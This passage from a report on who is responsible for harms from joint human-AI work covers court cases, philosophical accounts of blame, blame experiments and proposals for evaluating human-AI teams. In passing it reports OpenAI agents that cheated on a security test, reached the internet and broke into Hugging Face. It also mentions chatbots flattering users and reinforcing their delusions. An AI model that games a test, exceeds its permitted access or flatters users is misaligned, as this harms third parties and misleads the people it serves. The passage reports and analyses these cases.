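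These methods are least useful against people who want to cause harm, because both fields assume that the user is trying to get the right answer. Medical regulators ask about foreseeable misuse, but their examples of human failings are ones such as over-reliance and fatigue. Researchers can still borrow the comparison between people with and without the model, as uplift trials do, but they can't assume that an attacker will use the model as instructed.

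There is also a gap in who has to run such tests, because the medical principles apply to medical devices, and a product needs a medical purpose to count as one. One in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to a survey that Bean and colleagues cite. If a developer doesn't present its chatbot as a medical product, it may never have to find out how those people fare under these principles.

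## Who is legally liable for a joint output?

A developer may have to answer in court for how its chatbot affects people, even if it never tested for those effects. Liability here means a legal duty to stop a harm or pay for it, separate from regulators' rules and moral blame. Companies in these cases usually blame someone or something else, such as a reader who should have checked the text or a user who broke the rules. When courts rule on these defenses, they determine how much of a joint output counts as the user's.

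### "The user could have checked"

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's name and the word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary that appears above ordinary search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions. It also falsely linked the publisher to other companies, and the first source it cited was an article that didn't mention the publisher.

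The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected this defence on 28 May. German courts already hold newspapers liable for false front-page statements that make sense on their own, because many people read no further. The judges applied the same reasoning to the overview, since it gave a complete answer with no warning that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

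The judges also had to decide whether the words were Google's. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the judges treated the overview differently. The overview had its own wording and structure, and contained claims that were in none of its sources. The victims would also have had nobody else to sue, because the websites had not published those claims. Google could have compared the overview with its sources, but did not, even after the publisher complained.

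The order bans Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It awards no damages, and the publisher didn't have to prove Google was at fault. Google said in June it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December.

In September, a court in Aachen reached a similar result about AI Mode, in which Google's AI writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Google twice refused to act on the doctor's complaints. The judges observed that Google would have learned the statements were false if it had put his objections to its own AI.

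A Berlin court took the opposite view on 1 June, rejecting trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results because users understand these texts as summaries of other websites. The law firm Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search works in practice (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The two rulings can coexist, because a text might damage someone's reputation without being the search company's advertising. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle some of this in an appeal from a related case in Hamm.

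The defence has been more successful in the United States. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he soon established that the claim was false. The court held, among other things, that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact.

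The facts of the two cases explain much of the difference in outcome. In the Georgia case, the only known reader was a journalist who didn't believe the claim, while in the Munich case, Google could have shown the overview to anyone who looked up the publisher. A user who has spent an hour correcting a model is more like the journalist, so the Munich ruling is a limited guide to long conversations, especially ones in which the user supplies most of the claims.

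### "The AI acted by itself"

In 2024, Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline lost, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability*. He thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company can't disown its chatbot's promises.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

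Suppose a bakery's chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake is safe, and the customer has a reaction and sues. Under AB 316, the bakery can't defend itself by saying that the chatbot produced the false answer on its own. It can still argue that something else caused the reaction, or that the developer was partly at fault for changing the model without notice.

A developer might argue in its defence that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, and this sounds more convincing when the model is more erratic. But in negligence cases, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. For example, a company that supplies a chatbot to a bakery should expect it to get some facts about food wrong, even if the company couldn't predict the particular mistake.

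*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If Hugging Face sued under California law, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by saying that the agents had acted alone.

Farrar also describes a Harvard proposal to classify AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. The researchers compare systems with an accountable owner to dogs, and dangerous systems without one to wolves. AB 316 works for systems with an accountable owner but does little about dangerous systems without one, because a victim needs someone to sue.

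### "The user misused it"

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its November answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit* reports that the company cited risk factors from years before he used the chatbot, unauthorised use, and a clause limiting its liability. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

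The argument about causation is the most serious of these. A jury would have to consider what Raine would have done without ChatGPT, and a chat log can't show that directly. The count of 100 also doesn't settle much, because a model's output can include many replies urging someone to get help and others that do harm.

The misuse argument looks weaker. In American product liability cases, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's claim that the use was "unforeseeable", alongside its usage policy against using ChatGPT for self-harm. But OpenAI had foreseen that use if it wrote a rule against it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that OpenAI is blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management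 (2025)).

A separate problem with the limitation clause is that a contract usually binds only the people who agree to it. Raine's parents are suing partly over their own loss, and minors can often cancel contracts. The clause would be even less help against a claim by a stranger whom a user had injured.

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, partly over injuries to third parties. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Florida had also opened a criminal investigation in April. If a court finds that a user deliberately committed a crime, OpenAI can argue that the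 user's choice broke the causal link between its product and the deaths. That argument usually fails if the crime was foreseeable and the company had a duty to guard against it.

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. British Columbia had already sued the company in September.

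The eight states rely on consumer protection law, which makes the misuse defence less useful. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, which a state can usually prove without showing that the chatbot caused a particular death. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values. The suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

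### "The user made it"

From late December 2025, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared nearly naked. Elon Musk, whose company xAI ran both services, said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He was treating the user as the maker of the image and Grok as a tool.

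Regulators did not accept that this ended the company's responsibility. In January 2026, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X limited the feature to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The EU's December ban on such systems covers both providers and users.

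In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, bears on the argument that the user made the output. Under Section 230, a website is not treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides, so people generally can't sue it over what its users post. But the company that runs the website isn't protected if it is responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

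The leading case on that test concerned Roommates.com, a site for people looking to share a home. The site required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop that content because it had contributed materially to what was allegedly illegal about it. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open-ended text box.

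This test is hard to apply to a generated reply because the user and the company's model both contribute to the same text. It depends on who supplied the unlawful part, so the result for the tenant's post about her landlord could change with each edit. American courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI, so the right-hand column is only a prediction.

| What the model does | Source of the unlawful part | Is the company protected? |
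|---|---|---|
| Corrects the commas in a false accusation | The user | Probably |
| Shortens the accusation without changing its meaning | Mainly the user | Perhaps |
| Changes "hasn't returned" to "stole" | The model | Probably not |
| Adds that the landlord cheated dozens of people | The model | Very unlikely |
| Undresses a person in a photograph on request | The user's request and the model's image | Probably not |

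The last case is closest to Musk's argument because Grok added only what the user asked for. A company could compare its model to a photo editor, which nobody blames for a forged picture. However, Grok's user only asks for the forgery, rather than making it as a photo editor's user does.

A company that loses the protection is not automatically liable. The landlord would still have to prove defamation, and the tenant's decision to publish would matter a great deal.

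### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states implement through national law, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. An injured person must show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

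Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, including death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work at all. The Munich publisher could not have used these rules, because it is a company and the harm was to its reputation. A person diagnosed with an illness after weeks of delusional conversation might be able to use them.

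Such a person might still have trouble showing that the chatbot's words count as part of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would presumably cite this case, and the injured person would answer that the defect was in the software that produced the advice. The injured person's argument seems better when the software has a repeated fault, such as agreeing with whatever a user believes.

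The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. For example:

1. A woman presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her chat log and a medical report.
2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests for flattery, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
4. If the developer complies but the system's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she can show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.
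5. The developer can try to disprove anything the court has presumed.

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. The reduction depends on that fault, not on how much of the conversation the person wrote. A user who was ill may have done nothing wrong even if they typed most of the words, whereas a single instruction to disable a safeguard could count heavily against another user.

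A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability. If a user injures a neighbour by following a defective chatbot's advice, the neighbour can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover some of it from the user. Terms of use can't exclude or limit a developer's liability under these rules, so a clause like the one OpenAI cited against the Raine family would have no effect.

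### Proving who did what

All these arguments depend on records. The Munich publisher relied on emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a later results page to show what Google had displayed. Pfitzer advises people to save the answer immediately, along with the query, date and time, because the same search may produce a different answer a minute later.

Reconstructing longer joint work requires more:

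| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Who introduced a claim or an idea | The company running the service, and the user |
| Model version, hidden instructions and settings | Which system replied, and how the company had set it up | Developer and deployer |
| Memories, uploaded files and web pages | What the model was working from | Usually the company running the service |
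| Edits after the chat | What the user changed before publishing | The user or their employer |
| Approvals | Who decided to act, and what they had seen | The user's employer, if anyone |
| Safety alerts and staff reviews | What the developer knew, and when | Developer |

In the landlord's case, the published post alone wouldn't show who wrote "stole". The chat log would, but it might not show whether the tenant noticed the change before she posted it. An approval record marked "reviewed" would add little unless it also showed which version she saw.

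Examining one conversation may not be enough. Allan Brooks's chatbot could draw on details from his earlier chats, so a log of a single session would leave out part of what shaped the replies. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on a "full reading" of Raine's chat history, and both sides need all of it to check whether the other is quoting selectively. Rerunning the prompts is a poor substitute for the original logs, because models' outputs are partly random and companies retire old versions.

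AI agents make reconstruction harder. Farrar quotes Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard researchers, on how one agent might divide a task among thousands of others, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily follow. A log of every step would help, but somebody still has to record which steps a person approved.

Privacy limits how much chat data companies should keep. Chats contain medical details, secrets and accusations against people who never agreed to be mentioned. EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and often lets people demand deletion. It exempts records needed in legal claims, but a company rarely knows in advance which chats those will be.

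The two aims conflicted in a copyright case. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the conversations as evidence, but OpenAI objected that millions of the people affected had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

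As a compromise, the user could keep the transcript while the developer keeps only the model version, the time and a digital fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The fingerprint could show whether a transcript was genuine without the developer storing its text. This wouldn't help if the user had deleted the transcript, and a shared account or a stolen phone could still leave doubt about who typed the prompts.

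### Should the developer or the user pay?

The best argument for holding developers liable is that they see complaints from many users and can prevent the same harm to others by changing the model, while one user may never learn that others had the same problem. Schneier adds that a company would be liable for mistakes by human writers, so excusing it when AI makes the same mistakes would reward it for replacing those writers. He estimates that Google could produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second. This assumes that every search displays a summary and that a tenth contain errors, but even a small fraction of that number would be more than readers could correct by complaining one at a time.

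Developers would respond to liability partly by refusing requests. Grünecker warns of overly restrictive moderation. People with legitimate reasons to ask about poisons or security flaws would probably lose help first. Large companies could insure themselves more easily than small ones, which might leave users with fewer models.

The argument for holding users liable is that they know and decide things the developer doesn't. Suppose a tenant uses an AI system to write a post accusing her landlord of keeping her deposit. Unlike the developer, she knows whether the accusation is true, and she chooses whether to publish it. If the developer had to pay for every false accusation she supplied, she would have less reason to be honest and the developer would have more reason to monitor her writing.

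That case is much weaker when the user can't recognise the problem, like the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study or someone in the middle of a delusion. It therefore makes sense to hold users liable for what they knowingly add or choose to do, and developers for recurring faults that they could find and fix. When the tenant publishes "stole", both the tenant and the developer could be liable, and if a court found that they were, it would have to decide how much each should pay.

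## How do people divide blame, and can shares be calculated?

A court can make a company pay for a harm without deciding that anyone deserves moral blame. Moral blame usually depends on what people knew and what they could have done differently. When a person's work with a model causes harm, people usually blame somebody, even though the person may have known too little, and the developer may have controlled too little, for either to seem blameworthy.

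### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would produce a growing number of harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The instructions tell the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
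3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour during use. Its makers can't read what it has learned, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer, which could not have predicted or prevented that delay. He also thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it needs a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

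The third step fits chatbots only partly. A developer usually trains a model and leaves it unchanged until the next version, so the developer can test the same model that people will use. Matthias replies that statistics about a machine's general performance cannot rule out a particular error. That is true, but moral blame, like negligence in law, may require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could have known that a model trained on users' approval tends to flatter them, even if it could not have predicted Allan Brooks's theory of numbers.

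Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a machine without proper warnings. The responsibility gap in joint work is therefore probably narrower than he suggests, and limited to harm that occurs even though both the developer and the user took reasonable care.

He also considers having a human expert check the machine, but points out that people often use such machines because no expert is available. The person involved in co-creation may likewise be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

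### Accepting blame in advance

One reply is that somebody could agree to take the blame when no one else can fairly be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, discuss imaginary military robots that choose their own aims but can't suffer. Punishing such a robot would be pointless, and blaming a person who had no part in its actions would be unfair. They propose that a senior figure, such as a president or a general, should accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to a ship's captain answering for officers whose actions she did not cause.

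The agreement must be informed and voluntary. If nobody is willing to sign, the military should not deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using such robots at all, but they expect that anyone who did sign would work hard to make sure the robots behaved as they should.

Some joint work already follows this pattern. For example, a newspaper that takes editorial responsibility for an AI-written article has agreed to answer for text it may barely have edited. Developers, by contrast, have tended to limit their responsibility in their terms of use.

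Consent is the difficult part, because a user who clicks "I agree" rarely knows how often the model makes mistakes on the task, and an employee who must approve a model's decisions to keep a job is hardly free to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens say that responsibility someone was forced to accept arguably belongs to whoever forced them. But an outsider who sees only the employee's signature may not know that the employee was forced.

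### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for a failure even when they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the flying to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds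 after the sensors froze.

The pilots did make mistakes, but American news coverage concentrated on them even though Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The rules for certifying autopilots also treated handing over control with the specified notice as correct operation, so by that standard only the pilots had failed.

The same thing happened more quickly in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

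Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The manufacturer was blamed. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already looked into the cause. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents. Her evidence comes from a few famous cases and their news coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

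### Do people blame the human more?

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency in four online studies with 1,801 English speakers. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, made up of a human and either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide the responsibility between the two.

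The table shows how much responsibility participants gave the human member. In some studies they imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else in that role. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Person judged | Mistake | With an AI | With a colleague | d |
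|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Self | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Someone else | Falsified finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 (602 people) | Someone else | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Self | Irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 (601 people) | Self | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

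In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually prefer to blame others. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

The AI still received a good deal of the blame. In the first study, participants gave it slightly more than they gave themselves, and in the other studies it received between 35 and 44 points. Answers in the first study also varied more when the teammate was an AI, so individual answers could differ considerably from the average.

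Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the AI less than a human colleague because they see it as less free to act. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility that the human received. But participants rated each member's freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. Seeing the AI as having a mind did not explain the effect, and neither did feeling threatened by it.

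The sliders also left out the bank, the managers and the AI's developer, so a participant who mainly blamed the developer had to choose between the machine and the employee. The researchers did not register their plans in advance. All the studies concerned imaginary mistakes at a bank, so the results may not apply to doctors or programmers whose careers are at stake.

Earlier experiments found that people readily blame a machine when something goes wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest this is because those experiments treated the machine as separate from the person rather than as a teammate. They may be right, but their own studies didn't compare the two approaches.

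Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a different result from research on AI driving assistants. Participants insisted that the assistants were only tools, yet held them partly responsible for what happened to the drivers who used them. They did not hold an instrument without AI responsible in this way. The two sets of results can both be right, because one compares an AI with a colleague and the other with an ordinary instrument. People seem to give an AI more responsibility than an ordinary instrument but less than a colleague.

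### Less credit than blame

Participants in the driving research also gave the assistants more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. If that leaves drivers with less credit, it fits an argument by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. Earning full credit for work normally takes skill and effort, which a model may have supplied, but a person can deserve blame for carelessness, which takes no skill.

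Claude did the mathematics in the HAWK attack, so the researcher who worked with it can claim only limited credit for that part. But if they had carelessly published an attack on a cipher that banks rely on, leaving the mathematics to Claude would not excuse them.

This difference isn't necessarily unfair, since credit and blame have different conditions. But it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI when the work goes well. It also makes blank-check responsibility less attractive, because Champagne and Tonkens want the person who accepts the blame to receive the praise too, and observers may be unwilling to give it.

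### Calculating a degree of responsibility

Sliders make people divide a fixed 100 points. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, two computer scientists, define responsibility in a way that doesn't require the shares to add up to a fixed total. They ask how close an act came to deciding the result:

**Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)**

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act decided the result. An act that did not help cause the result scores 0.

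Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any one of her supporters could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

Suppose a model inserts a false claim into an article, and the user publishes it without checking. The article would have been accurate if the model had left the claim out or the user had checked and removed it. Either change alone would have been enough, so the model and the user each score 1. The scores add up to 2, so they can't be used as percentages to divide a bill.

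In another case, the model's text and the user's notes both contain the false claim, and a program automatically combines them into a newsletter. Either source alone would have put the claim in the newsletter. The model's text would have decided the result only if the notes had been accurate. That is one change, so the text scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2. The notes also score 1/2.

The scores depend on the details. Suppose the program reads the model's text first and opens the notes only if something is missing. The notes then play no part and score 0. The model's text scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the calculation may consider a case where the text is accurate, the notes contain the false claim and the program still ignores them. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice to whoever sets up the calculation.

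The formula also doesn't account for how much each party contributed. A model that writes 600 words and a user who adds one sentence both score 1 if the harm needed both contributions. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting contributions by size, but even with this weighting, a small act still scores 1 if changing that act alone would change the result.

### When nobody could have prevented it

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, treat responsibility as a yes-or-no question. They consider people or machines that act in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. A party is responsible for a bad result if, on its turn, it could have prevented that result whatever the later parties did.

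This can make several parties responsible. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have saved them, so both are responsible. The same is true of the unchecked article, because either the model or the user could have kept the false claim out. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and worry that each party will blame the other.

It can also leave nobody responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board votes against an innocent prisoner. The board couldn't have guaranteed that he would live, because the governor might have refused clemency. The governor can't save him once the board has voted no. Similarly, when the user's notes contain the false claim, the model can't keep it out of the newsletter. The user couldn't have guaranteed an accurate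 newsletter either, because the model might have added the claim anyway.

The table compares the two accounts and adds a case in which an editor must approve the newsletter.

| Case | Chockler and Halpern | Jiang and Naumov |
|---|---|---|
| The model inserts a false claim and the user publishes it unchecked | Model 1, user 1 | Both responsible |
| The claim is in the model's text and the user's notes, and publication is automatic | Model 1/2, user 1/2 | Nobody responsible |
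| The claim is in the model's text and the user's notes, and an editor approves publication | Model 1/2, user 1/2, editor 1 | Only the editor responsible |

Giving someone the final say closes the responsibility gap, because that person can always refuse. This supports requiring human approval, but it also shows how an organisation could create a moral crumple zone. An editor who approves fifty newsletters an hour and has no way to spot a false claim still counts as the only responsible party, because she could have rejected them all.

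A small team could check its process for such gaps by listing every combination of choices. This becomes impractical as the number of parties grows, because 30 parties with two choices each have over a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether a process can leave nobody responsible, or several parties responsible, is so hard in general that a fast method almost certainly doesn't exist. This difficulty matters little for one writer using a chatbot, but it matters a good deal when an AI agent divides a task among hundreds of others.

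### What the numbers leave out

Neither calculation of responsibility accounts for whether the parties knew that their acts would cause harm. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations she thinks possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person who fires the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each person thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a blame of 1/10.

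Suppose the user who publishes the unchecked article thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it contains a false claim. Her degree of blame is then 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If she should have known that the model makes false claims in 30 per cent of such articles, her degree of blame is 0.3. The formula doesn't determine which probability to use. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects, and whose blame depends on whether a court considers what he knew or what he should have known.

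Ideas about what is normal also affect how people divide blame. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes this into account. If everyone in an office publishes without checking, the missing check may hardly seem like a cause, and colleagues may, rightly or wrongly, blame the model alone.

Jiang and Naumov's definition of responsibility also leaves out duty. They describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light, as a careful driver should, and was hit by a heavy lorry that could not stop in time. Under their definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have avoided it by driving on, while the lorry driver is not. Most people would want to know what duties each driver had and whether they met them, for example whether the lorry was following too closely. In joint work, they would want to know whether checking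 the facts was part of the user's job.

The calculations can't show whether a model can be responsible. A model gets a responsibility score of 1 when its output decides the result, but Chockler and Halpern also apply their measure to the states of ordinary computer programs, which nobody blames. Champagne and Tonkens hold that a responsible agent must be able to suffer punishment. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, responsibility for an AI agent's actions should probably pass to its owner or manufacturer.

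The model's score can't simply be passed to its developer, because the developer didn't write the false claim. The developer chose to release a model that sometimes produces such claims, and that decision needs its own calculation. Suppose five rival models would have produced the same false claim, and the user would have turned to one of them if this model hadn't existed. The developer's decision would make a difference only if all five rivals were absent, so one way of setting up the calculation gives it a score of just 1/6. A developer would then score lower simply because its competitors were careless, which is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of fault.

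## What has been proposed for evaluating joint outcomes?

People usually divide responsibility for joint work after something has gone wrong. Researchers have also proposed ways to find problems earlier, either by testing people and models together or by identifying how their joint work tends to fail. Most of these proposals are recent, and few have much evidence to support them.

### Three tiers of testing

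Kulveit and colleagues think the usual benchmarks push AI development in the wrong direction. These benchmarks typically compare a model working alone with a person working alone, so developers compete to build models that can replace people. Models get no credit for good questions, expressions of uncertainty or helping the user learn. The most accurate model also isn't always the best partner, because its mistakes may be harder to predict.

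They would keep standalone benchmarks, but only as the lowest of three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks screen a model for basic abilities. They are fast and cheap.
2. Tests with simulated users let developers try out changes to how a model works with people, at moderate cost.
3. Trials with real participants are slow and expensive, so developers would run them mainly for systems close to release.

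In the upper tiers, evaluators would choose from three groups of measures:

- the team's results, including their quality and originality, how consistent they are, and how much time they took
- effects on the person, such as what they learned, how hard they had to think, whether they relied on the model to the right degree and whether they felt in control
- the collaboration itself, such as how much explaining it took, how well the model adapted to its partner and how the two recovered from mistakes

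The right measure depends on how the person and the model divide the work. If a model drafts a report and a person edits it, evaluators might measure how much the editing improves the draft. If a person supervises a model that makes decisions, evaluators should measure what share of the model's errors the person catches and how long the person stays attentive.

For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source software. Some programmers would work alone and others with a model, either at the same time or by taking turns, and the model would also work alone. Researchers would count the problems solved and check how often programmers were right to accept or reject the model's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without the model before and after, to see whether working with it had improved or weakened their skills. The proposal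 comes with no experimental results, so nobody knows yet how well these measures would work together.

User satisfaction, another proposed measure, needs particular care because people may approve of conversations that harm them, as Allan Brooks probably did for most of his three weeks with ChatGPT. If evaluators combined all the measures into one score, a flattering model could offset bad results by pleasing its users.

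### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) had already made a similar proposal in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. They call a human-AI team a "centaur". A centaur evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. Researchers may also publish transcripts so that others can learn from what went wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly want to encourage models to be better partners. Haupt and Brynjolfsson are more interested in the economics, and treat a team rather like a factory that turns capital and labour into goods. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, gives this formula:

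**Y = f(K, L)**

Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of text or computing the model may use, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting L to zero gives the performance of the model alone, and setting K to zero gives that of the person alone. Researchers need these two results, plus the team's, to calculate the uplift and synergy ratios, U and S.

The formula also shows what an extra minute of human time is worth. Suppose a model scores 60 on a code-review task alone, 70 with ten minutes of a programmer's time and 72 with twenty. The first ten minutes add one point each on average, and the next ten add a fifth of a point each. An employer could use these figures to decide how much review to pay for. On a dangerous task, a score that was high with no human time and barely rose with more would be a warning that an attacker doesn't need skill or patience.

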